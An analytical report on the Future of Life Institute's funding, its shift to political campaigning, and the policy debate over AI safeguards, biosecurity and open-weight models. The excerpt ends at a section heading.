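According to Siviq's account of its first return, Lightcone had an address in Nevada, no employees, and four directors: Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. All four are also on FLI's five-member board, whose other member is Krakovna. Much of Lightcone's initial money came as shares and similar investments. In 2022 it made one grant, $10 million to SVCF for a donor-advised fund, and it ended the year with $147.7 million.

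It has supported FLI ever since. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 report gifts of investments worth $4.25 million and $21.05 million. Kindora lists Lightcone grants to FLI for exactly these amounts, though it labels both 2026. According to Siviq, only $86,620 of FLI's contributions in 2024 came from outside its group of related organisations.

The Future of Life Institute's latest audit, in its *Financial Statements* for 2025, shows $45,197,838 from Lightcone and less than $37,000 in all other contributions. The auditor noted that one donor supplied 99% of the institute's revenue.

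| Year | Contributions to FLI | Of which from Lightcone | FLI's expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | None | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | None | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $4.25 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $21.05 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

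FLI now draws on Lightcone roughly as a university draws on its endowment. According to its website, "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending in 2025. In accounting, a true endowment is money that a donor has required a charity to keep permanently. Buterin set no such requirement, so the directors can spend the principal as well as the earnings at any time.

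The arrangement has made some descriptions of FLI's wealth misleading. Bordelon wrote in March 2024 that the institute's assets were far larger than those of many well-known policy organisations, although FLI itself had finished 2023 with $1.2 million. He was right about the wider group, which is the more useful measure, but anyone who read only FLI's own accounts would think the money was gone.

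FLI had not spent the whole gift on campaigns by the time Buterin wrote. Malwa wrote that FLI was "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars" in ways that troubled Buterin, but its total expenses from 2023 to 2025, including grants to others, were about $80 million. The total reaches hundreds of millions only if it includes FLI's 2022 transfers to its own affiliates, which were mostly a way of storing money. Buterin's fear about "big money pools" is therefore more about what FLI could spend than what it had already spent. Still, its spending rose by more than two and a half times in 2025, and a growing share went to political and public campaigning.

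### What remains

The most recent figure for Lightcone's assets is $174.4 million, on Kindora's page. It appears to be for the end of 2024, since the page lists the grants FLI booked in 2023 and 2024 but not the much larger amount it received in 2025.

That is more than Lightcone had at the end of 2022, even though it made about $46 million in grants in the meantime. FLI sent it another $6.5 million, probably in 2023. Investment gains or transfers from elsewhere in the group must have supplied most of the rest, roughly $65 million. FLI and its affiliates have thus lost a large part of Buterin's gift in bad markets and earned some back in good ones.

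If Lightcone started 2025 with $174.4 million and gave FLI $45.2 million, it would have had about $129 million left before counting its investment returns and its grants to others, enough to fund FLI at its 2025 level for just under three years. This rough estimate is probably too low for the group as a whole, because it leaves out the donor-advised fund and whatever the Future of Life Foundation still has. If most of the missing $180 million from 2022 is still in a donor-advised fund, the group could have more than twice the amount estimated from Lightcone's accounts.

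FLI says on its website that it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base", but according to its auditor it did no fundraising in 2025. It has little need to raise money. This helps it criticize the AI industry, because it can refuse money from AI companies and nobody can silence it by threatening to withdraw a grant. But it also removes a check that most charities face. When an ordinary campaigning group changes its methods, some donors may object and stop giving. FLI's donor is a foundation whose directors also sit on FLI's board, so it is unlikely to object to the board's decisions.

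### What Buterin could control after the gift

The gift was unconditional, so Buterin kept no right to direct its use. The Future of Life Institute states that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions.

The accounts support this. At the end of 2021, when FLI still had most of the gift, its return for that year reported $537,063,467 in net assets without donor restrictions and none with them. The 2025 audit also classifies all of FLI's net assets as free of donor restrictions, but this is little evidence of the terms Buterin set, because by then FLI held only $4.3 million, nearly all of it from Lightcone.

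FLI's affiliate, Lightcone, reported its own money differently. Its 2022 return listed the entire $147.7 million as subject to donor restrictions but did not specify them. They may only require Lightcone to support the Future of Life Foundation's mission, which is what Lightcone exists to do. Even so, FLI apparently passed the money on with more restrictions than it had when FLI received it.

One way Buterin could have kept some control was to make a *restricted gift*, which a charity may spend only on the purposes its donor names. If he had limited the money to research on biosecurity and secure hardware, for example, FLI would have had to record it separately and could not have used it for advertising or lobbying. Restrictions often achieve less than donors hope, because a charity can spend the restricted money on work it would have paid for anyway and spend its other funds on anything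 else. FLI would have found that difficult in 2021, when it had only $2.4 million of its own. A restriction on hundreds of millions would have determined most of what it did.

The other obvious choice was a *staged gift*, in which the donor pays in instalments and can stop if the charity fails to meet agreed conditions. This would have suited a dispute like this one, since Buterin objects to a change of method that came after he gave the money. He could have withheld the next payment when FLI turned to politics. But he was trying to get rid of SHIB before its price collapsed, and the remaining tokens might have been worthless by the last instalment. To avoid that, he would have needed a trustee or a donor-advised fund to sell all the tokens at once and release the money in stages. Setting that up takes time and lawyers, which is a lot of trouble for a gift he thought would bring in $10–25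 million.

Buterin might have done best to let FLI use the first $25 million for any purpose and ask it to agree with him on how to use anything above that. This condition would not have restricted FLI if his estimate of the amount had been right, and it would have covered the excess when the estimate proved too low.

Controlling how FLI used the gift would also have had drawbacks. FLI told Buterin that circumstances had changed since 2021, and the speed of AI progress plainly has. Strict terms set in May 2021 would have tied FLI to a plan made before ChatGPT, when neither side knew how soon the technology would matter. They would also have given Buterin more power over FLI's politics and more responsibility for them, and made it harder for FLI to claim independence from a rich donor. Critics of AI safety groups already complain about the influence of technology billionaires.

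Buterin ended up with more influence over the Indian half of the gift, because CryptoRelief passed part of it to his own initiative, Balvi. The two recipients are only partly comparable, since CryptoRelief was a temporary emergency fund and FLI is a permanent institution with its own staff and views. He can get FLI to hear his concerns, as he did in private, and he can refuse to give again, but that threat has little force against an institute that has run for years on his first gift.

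## How the institute turned to political campaigning

Buterin is right that FLI campaigns far more now than it did when he gave it the tokens, but its political work grew over several years rather than through the single decision that "pivot" suggests. From 2014 to 2020 it mainly made research grants and held conferences, according to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, though it also gathered signatures for a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. It then began lobbying in Washington. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* connects it with bills from 2021 and 2022, mostly about funding for science agencies and technological competition with China. The pause letter that made FLI widely known came later, in 2023.

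Buterin's claim is really about proportions, which FLI's accounts can test only in part.

### Spending from 2023 to 2025

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |
| Grants to charities | $9.2 million (56%) | $7.3 million (42%) | $26.7 million (58%) |
| Marketing and communications | $0.96 million (6%) | $1.86 million (11%) | $5.79 million (13%) |
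| Payroll | $2.6 million (16%) | $3.6 million (20%) | $5.0 million (11%) |
| Legal and professional fees | $1.9 million (12%) | $2.0 million (12%) | $4.4 million (9%) |
| Everything else | $1.7 million (10%) | $2.7 million (15%) | $4.3 million (9%) |

The figures come from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) accounts for 2023 and 2024 and its audit for 2025. Marketing spending grew sixfold in two years, while total spending nearly tripled. The percentages in the table understate how much FLI's own work changed because they include grants, which pay for other organisations' work. Excluding grants, marketing rose from 13% of spending in 2023 to 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

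Marketing spending is a poor measure of political spending, however. On its website, the Future of Life Institute calls the same item "media and outreach", which could cover an advertisement for regulation or a video explaining how AI works. Some political spending is also recorded under other headings. Payroll includes the salaries of FLI's policy staff, and its outside lobbyists are probably paid from legal and professional fees, which more than doubled in 2025.

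Grants made up about two-thirds of the increase in 2025, and they are the main reason the totals don't show how much FLI spent on cultural and political action. The share was 13% of that year's spending if only marketing counts, and 96% if every grant and programme expense does. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires knowing who got the $26.7 million in grants and what they did with it.

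### Who received the 2025 grants

Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight of that year's grants to institutions, without amounts. Most of them paid for work on public opinion or policy:

- "Unmasking AI", a reporting initiative on Big Tech's ties to governments and the dangers of AI, which aims to raise public awareness and change regulation. FLI has no editorial control over it.
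- HITRECORD, a media company, for online content about AI safety and risk.
- "Organized Intelligence", a faith-informed initiative in Utah on the ethical and spiritual side of AI.
- The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme, which develops visions of a good technological future.
- "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project to steer AI development towards the interests of families.
- The Talos Fellowship, which starts people on careers in European AI policy.

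The other two grants gave general support to CARMA, which studies the risks of transformative AI and argues for its findings, and to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which promotes research and tries to shape policy. Some of that money may have paid for technical safety work, but none of the eight grants was mainly for it.

This list probably leans towards advocacy, because FLI separately lists the many 2025 grants it made through requests for proposals, and researchers often get their money that way. But one of the 2025 requests was for public engagement. Granted AI, a funding database, describes it as support for projects that "engage, educate, and activate" the public and other groups with a stake in AI.

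FLI still funds research. In November 2025 it was taking applications for the doctoral fellowships named after Buterin, which pay five years of fees and, in the US, Britain and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. It also spent 18 months on a joint project about how AI affects other global risks, including biological and cyber threats. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) marked the project with a gala in May.

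The research grants with published amounts are small. Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $80,300, about 0.3% of the year's total. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 grants totaling $240,000, about 3% of its grants that year, for using AI on problems such as poverty and energy. Neither example shows much about where most of the money went. FLI's 2025 tax return should list its larger US recipients and the amounts they received, but someone would still have to judge how much of CARMA's work, for instance, is research.

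Some grants overlap with FLI's campaigns. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the actor who founded HITRECORD, signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence and took part in its Washington assembly in 2026. The family project's description closely matches the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. This is not improper, since charities often fund people who agree with them, but it makes it unrealistic to separate the grants cleanly from the campaigning. The overlap also suggests that part of the $26.7 million helped build the coalition FLI presented in 2026.

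### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's best-known campaigns have asked for progressively more, and increasingly they have asked governments rather than companies.

| Campaign | Launch | Demand | Support or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments | March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 signatures |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 signatures |
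| Protect What's Human | February 2026 | State and federal safety rules for AI | Up to $8 million |
| The Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 33 principles, among them the prohibition of 2025 | 908 people and 313 organisations |

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first asked the laboratories to stop, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The letter probably cost little, since FLI spent less than $1 million on all its marketing in 2023. In October of that year, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a second letter, which had "AI Licensing" in its title and called for three specific US policies. Licensing would require companies to get permission before building, whereas the pause would have left them free to build whatever they liked after six months.

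FLI was also lobbying in Brussels, where it had a better chance of getting a law passed. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI according to its use, with stricter rules for hiring or policing than for video games. A model such as GPT-4 has no single use, so much of the responsibility could have fallen on the businesses that adapted it rather than the company that trained it. FLI argued that the law should also cover these general-purpose models. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires their developers to document them, and requires the developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Others asked for this too, and ChatGPT's release midway through the negotiations made the gap in the draft hard to ignore. Still, this is the clearest case of FLI arguing for a rule that then became law.

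The 2025 statement is much shorter than the pause letter, and the prohibition it calls for has no time limit. The Future of Life Institute wants the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions can be read as a pause or as something close to a permanent ban, depending on how hard one thinks the scientific problem is. Meeting them also requires research, because there can be no consensus that superintelligence is controllable until someone works out how to control it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named among the signatories Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House.

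FLI moved to mass advertising on 9 February 2026, five weeks before Buterin's post. Hardin (2026) announced the Protect What's Human campaign in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. It would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum in each. The campaign's maximum budget was larger than FLI's total marketing spending in 2025. All five states were due to elect a senator that November. As a charity, FLI could not support or oppose candidates, but according to the announcement, the campaign would show how policymakers were "at odds with their constituents".

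The advertisements have little to do with human extinction. They praise "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and argue that a machine can't take pride in a day's work. The announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. FLI does care about these issues, but they are far from the roadmap Buterin remembers. Campaigning on them also puts FLI's own aims at risk, because a voter won over by an advertisement about jobs may be satisfied with a law about jobs, which would not address the race to superintelligence.

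### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI gathered the Declaration's first supporters in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. According to G20 Interfaith's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre opened the meeting by telling them that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI to be regulated. Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) notes that the coalition wrote the principles over several workshops, but FLI wrote the preamble. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and decisions.

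Hardin (2026) announced the result on 4 March in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. The published text has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34.

Some of the principles are specific enough to become law. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, pre-release tests of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It rejects legal personhood for AI. It also says that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement or resist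 shutdown. Other principles, such as "authentic value", are closer to aspirations and would be hard to write into a statute.

The Declaration that Buterin praised repeats the 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word, and calls for independent overseers with the authority to forbid a system before anyone builds it. It also opposes AI monopolies, limits on free speech, and company influence over regulators. Buterin probably liked it partly for these safeguards against the abuse of power, although a principle against monopolies does not itself provide a way to prevent them.

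Support for the principles was broad but had limits. By 5 December 2026 the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as well as Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's main trade union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement asking for stronger bargaining rights and for workers to have a say in how employers use AI. *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), a public petition by the campaign group Ekō, reduced the principles to their five headings and set a target of a million signatures.

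FLI also commissioned polling to show that voters agreed. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. It found that 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI, and the rest were unsure. It also found that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. Respondents chose between opposing statements, which shows which side they lean towards but not how much they care. Someone who prefers oversight may still vote based on petrol prices, and the question about speed did not test whether respondents would accept slower growth or a narrower lead over China.

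On 15 September FLI brought the coalition to Washington for a day-long Pro-Human Assembly. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke after him, wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether. Both men attacked the power of the technology companies, but their plans for China conflict, because the US would struggle to persuade China to sign a treaty while trying to cut off its supply of chips. The Declaration avoids this conflict by not mentioning China.

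Aguirre has since helped found another group, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 organisations on four continents. It coordinates policy work, tests campaign messages and seeks alliances with countries other than the US and China. Its engineering side plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair".

### The role of Future of Life Action and Research

FLI's 2025 audit lists another affiliate, Future of Life Action and Research, with Aguirre among its directors. Longterm Wiki, an online database about AI risk, describes it as FLI's 501(c)(4) advocacy arm, which would allow it to lobby without limit. The database's own check in March 2026 could not confirm this from the FLI page it cited. The description is probably right, since it fits the name and many large charities have an affiliate of this kind.

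The affiliate barely figured in FLI's accounts at the end of 2025. It owed FLI $2,883 for shared salaries and other costs, while the Future of Life Foundation owed $959,308. These are unpaid balances on a single day, so the affiliate may have spent more during the year or raised money elsewhere. But the audit lists no grant from FLI to the affiliate, and a large payment to a related organisation would normally be included, so the affiliate probably received little of the $26.7 million in grants.

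FLI ran its most visible campaigning in its own name. Hardin's February announcement names it as the organisation behind Protect What's Human. Its formal lobbying has been modest, with US filings totalling about $450,000 through March 2026 for work by the law firm Dentons, according to Congress Wiki. That is less than a tenth of FLI's marketing bill for 2025 alone, and under half of what the fixed spending test would allow a charity in a single year. If FLI has become mainly political, it did so through advertising, grants and coalitions, and only to a small extent through lobbyists. It could use Future of Life Action and Research if it ever needed to lobby on a larger scale.

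### FLI's case for political action

FLI argues that AI companies will not stop voluntarily and that there is too little time to wait for research to remove the danger. It relies heavily on the companies' own statements. FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes this case against Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds even better AI.

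In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". By then Anthropic was already handing more and more of its development to AI. It disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that its Claude models write over 90% of their own code. The evaluation group METR found evidence that the company's use of AI had nearly doubled the speed of its development. FLI's doctoral fellowships last five years, so a student who starts one now may finish after the research would have been most useful.

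On this view, even good research would not be enough, because no company has to act on it. If researchers proved that a certain way of training AI was unsafe, a company that gave it up would lose time, customers and investors to any rival that carried on. Each company might therefore continue even if all of them accepted the proof. Promises don't solve the problem either. FLI points out that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause development it could not make safe. A law applies to competitors too, so a company doesn't fall behind them by being careful. Aguirre therefore asks Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to "push for binding legislation that requires their competitors to do the same".

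In *Control Inversion*, a study that FLI promotes, Aguirre adds that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their builders. If he is right, winning the race brings no lasting advantage, and every company and country has a selfish reason to want enforceable limits that apply to everyone in it.

The companies also try to influence the rules. FLI says Anthropic refused to back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and it accuses technology-funded political committees of spending heavily on the 2026 elections. The Pro-Human AI Coalition makes the same point in its slogan, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." If nobody organises on the other side, legislators will hear mostly from people with a financial interest in weak rules. Aguirre's bipartisan polling shows that the public already leans FLI's way, and in Aguirre's view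 it needs only to be heard.

This is a strong argument that somebody must lobby for binding law, but a weaker one for FLI's methods. It doesn't show whether $8 million of advertising about work and family will produce a law that limits superintelligence, or whether the same money would do more if it paid a few specialists to draft bills. Legislatures can also only require safety tests that somebody has invented. The argument is strongest if politics and research depend on each other, which is a reason for FLI to keep funding both.

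FLI's tone has also hardened. Tegmark and Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares of MIRI. FLI's announcement quotes it as a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but the published text asks people to "reject its reckless attempt to amass power" and does not mention curbing anyone's influence. The two versions may be different drafts. Either way, FLI is clearly not promoting Anthropic as the responsible company that deserves to win.

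### What FLI wants from legislators, and what it has won

FLI supports a legal ban on superintelligence, binding limits on recursive self-improvement, liability for AI developers, and rules to protect children from chatbots. It also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November. It objects to federal rules that would weaken state laws. FLI complained that a draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would do this and would not protect adequately against catastrophes.

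The bill in Congress closest to FLI's main demand would ban the development of superintelligence. Sanders previewed it at FLI's assembly and introduced it with Representative Greg Casar later that month, but it has not become law. Stan (2026) reported in *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. The timing is convenient for FLI, but it doesn't show that the assembly changed her mind.

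The people who could pass such a law remain opposed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress "cannot put a moratorium on this" because China would overtake America, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He wanted companies to police safety themselves. Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated. By then, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown themselves, three years after ignoring FLI's request for one. NPR attributed this mainly to worries about data centres and AI's growing influence, and to warnings from company insiders, so FLI can claim at most part of the credit.

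FLI has had more success with smaller, more practical requests. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. In late 2025 five leading AI companies answered the survey for FLI's AI Safety Index, a scorecard of their safety practices, for the first time. Both results give officials and the public new information, though neither restrains the most powerful systems.

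After the November elections, Kleinman (2026) said in *Statement*, on behalf of FLI's US policy team, that "the pro-human movement is winning". He added that voters in conservative and liberal states had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and rebuked some who took money from Silicon Valley. He named no candidates and offered no evidence that the issue of AI had decided any race or that FLI's advertisements had changed votes.

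## Whether relying on safeguards leads to bans on open models

Buterin's biosafety example runs from safeguards to a ban on open-weight models in four steps, and each depends on conditions that he left unstated.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Developers put safeguards into AI models and DNA synthesisers | Campaigners trust the safeguards enough to neglect other defences |
| People get round the safeguards | Doing so is cheap, and gives them help they could not easily find elsewhere |
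| Open-weight models become the gap | Open models are nearly as capable as the closed ones whose safeguards still work |
| Pressure grows for a ban | Campaigners and officials think a ban would work, and prefer it to testing, screening or better defences |

### How well safeguards hold

Developers have not put safeguards everywhere they could. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe the safeguards on leading AI models as mostly voluntary. Only 3% of the specialised AI tools that biologists use for design work had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

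Where safeguards do exist, evaluations from 2025 and 2026 generally find that the best-protected closed models slow determined experts down but don't stop all of them, and that open-weight models are much less protected. A company can monitor and repair a closed model, but not the copies of an open one that others have downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese open model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Buterin's phrase "very fragile" is a fair description of such safeguards.

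A fragile safeguard can still be worth having. In June 2025 FLI and the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 experts to a roundtable in Washington on AI and biology. Participants called model safeguards "necessary but insufficient", according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). They wanted several layers of defence, including checks on DNA orders, monitoring, and preparations for an attack that gets through. Each layer makes an attack slower and more expensive, and gives someone another chance to detect it.

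Suppose an attacker has to get past three layers of defense, one of which is the model's safeguards, and each layer independently stops 70% of attempts. Then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of attempts succeed. Without the model's safeguards, 9% succeed, so even an imperfect safeguard prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But an attacker who can try twenty times has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once against three layers, and an 85% chance against two.

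These numbers are invented, and real layers are not independent, because someone skilled enough to beat one is probably better than average at beating the next. Still, the example shows why both sides have a point: layers protect well against a person who tries once and much less well against one who can keep trying. It therefore matters a great deal whether a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker. The operator of a closed model can close an account after a suspicious request, while someone with a downloaded model can try again in private as often as they like.

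### Whether screening is fragile too

Buterin criticised safeguards in AI models and in synthesis devices in the same sentence, but they fail in different ways. A company that makes DNA to order is much like the operator of a closed model. It knows the customer, sees the order, and can refuse it or report it. Retraining an AI model doesn't remove that check, which is probably why participants at the Washington roundtable thought measures outside the model were the most practical available. A synthesiser in a customer's own laboratory is harder to safeguard, because the manufacturer can build in a check but no longer controls the machine.

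Screening's biggest weakness is coverage. The Belfer Center points out that it does not bind the whole private market, so a customer refused by a careful supplier may simply go to another. Lists of known dangers also go out of date. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms.

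A law could fix the coverage problem, and the demand for one has unusually wide support. In a June 2026 open letter, researchers and AI developers called on legislators to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). According to FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that manufacture synthetic DNA (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

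This weakens Buterin's argument somewhat. People who lose faith in model safeguards can ask for something other than a ban on open models, and many already do. The defences Buterin prefers can also be fragile. One of them is early detection, and BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological attacks on cities, lost much of its credibility because harmless natural microbes kept setting off false alarms.

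### What FLI has proposed

FLI has asked for rules that could stop developers from publishing the most capable open-weight models, but as far as its main policy papers show, it has never asked for a general ban on open-weight models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), a set of recommendations to Congress, contains the most detailed version. FLI wanted government-approved auditors to test advanced open-weight models before release, and wanted somebody to have the authority to suspend a release if the safeguards were insufficient. The auditors would have to assume that users could remove any safeguards the developer had built in. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent their models from being retrained for illegal purposes.

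That last condition is sensible, but it makes the test very demanding. If safeguards can't count in a model's favour, an open model passes only if it would be acceptable without any. Better refusals wouldn't help a model with dangerous capabilities pass, so its developer would have to remove those capabilities, invent safeguards that survive retraining, or keep the weights private.

FLI went a little further in March 2025. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, its chief government affairs officer, Van Beek (2025), proposed export controls on a small category of models that could help with catastrophic cyberattacks or biological weapons, and wrote that "there should not be an open-source exception". Export controls normally restrict what crosses a border, but weights on a public website can be downloaded from any country. A developer that could not get a licence to export such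 a model therefore could not publish its weights for Americans either.

Van Beek then argued that a company's terms of service would not deter foreign agents, so the government needed fail-safes in the chips that run these models. He wanted the chips to stop working unless their licences were continually renewed. A year before Buterin's post, an FLI paper had already followed part of the progression he describes, moving from rules that users can ignore to limits on publication and control of the hardware.

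The proposal was also narrower than the one Buterin fears. Van Beek wrote that "not all models are dangerous" and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to decide which ones were. But a narrow rule can come to cover more models without being changed. In 2024 FLI suggested requiring a licence to distribute models above a certain size, and gave 100 billion parameters as an example. It noted that a related threshold, based on the computing used in training, covered fewer than ten systems at the time. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That is 28 times FLI's example. Unless regulators keep raising such a threshold, a rule meant for a handful of systems will eventually cover most of the useful ones.

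FLI has not relied on safeguards alone. The 2024 paper also called for federal spending on protective equipment, new medical treatments and ultraviolet technology, which are close to the defences Buterin wants to fund. Safeguards may still have been FLI's main approach, as he says. FLI seems to have published nothing as detailed about open weights in 2026. Aguirre's new coalition promises "open" AI, but that need not mean published weights.

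### The dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled in mid-July, made the question urgent. Within a day, it had displaced Anthropic's best available model at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, and it cost far less to use. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, said the administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using such models. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence.

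American companies objected quickly. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its site. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control a model after its release. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a market with only a few closed models concentrates risk in a few targets.

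Many of the letter's signatories had money at stake. They included Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, and DoorDash, from which the House committees demanded documents in their inquiry into Chinese models. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI income from closed models, also signed. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could become "full AI communism", Scientific American reported.

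The better arguments for open weights hold regardless of who signed the letter. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that building a biological weapon takes far more than text, including expertise, materials and a laboratory. Governments can restrict some of those without touching AI. Foreign models would remain available whatever Washington did to American developers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, estimated in June that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so any ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Anthropic Fable saga proves we have opened AI Pandora's box* (2026).

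A delay can be valuable, however, if defenders use it. The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that above a certain level of capability, publishing a model would cause many deaths in expectation, because the necessary defences against biological attacks are not yet in place. On this view, a restriction on open weights could be temporary, since better screening would reduce the danger and much better biodefence would eventually remove it.

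In a 27 July post for Anthropic, which had not signed the industry letter, Dario Amodei doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might act quickly with ordinary materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The letter is mostly about cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a weakness within hours of finding it. The case for open models is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, though it has weakened in cybersecurity too.

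In July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that releasing the model's weights made sense because it was still below the frontier and probably had no dangerous hacking abilities. But in September an American developer reported that a newer open model, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

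These events are a reason to limit the publication of dangerous weights. They are a much weaker reason to ban American companies from using Chinese models, the policy mainly under discussion in Washington. Amodei opposed such a ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The ban would shield American AI companies from competition while criminals kept downloading the models. Keeping the models from criminals would require stopping a company in Beijing from publishing its weights, which Congress cannot do alone.

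Amodei's alternative was mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which he admitted would need China's cooperation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment. Neither proposal is called a ban, but both share a problem with FLI's 2024 proposal. If a model is dangerous without safeguards, and its safeguards are easy to remove, its developer will have to keep the weights private if the testing is honest.

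Scott Alexander noticed this in his August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that Anthropic had endorsed open models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Once they do, a testing rule amounts to a ban on the best open models. That could change if researchers find safeguards that survive retraining. Amodei mentions promising early work on such safeguards, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards and better public preparedness could make open models safer.

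### How close Washington has come to a ban

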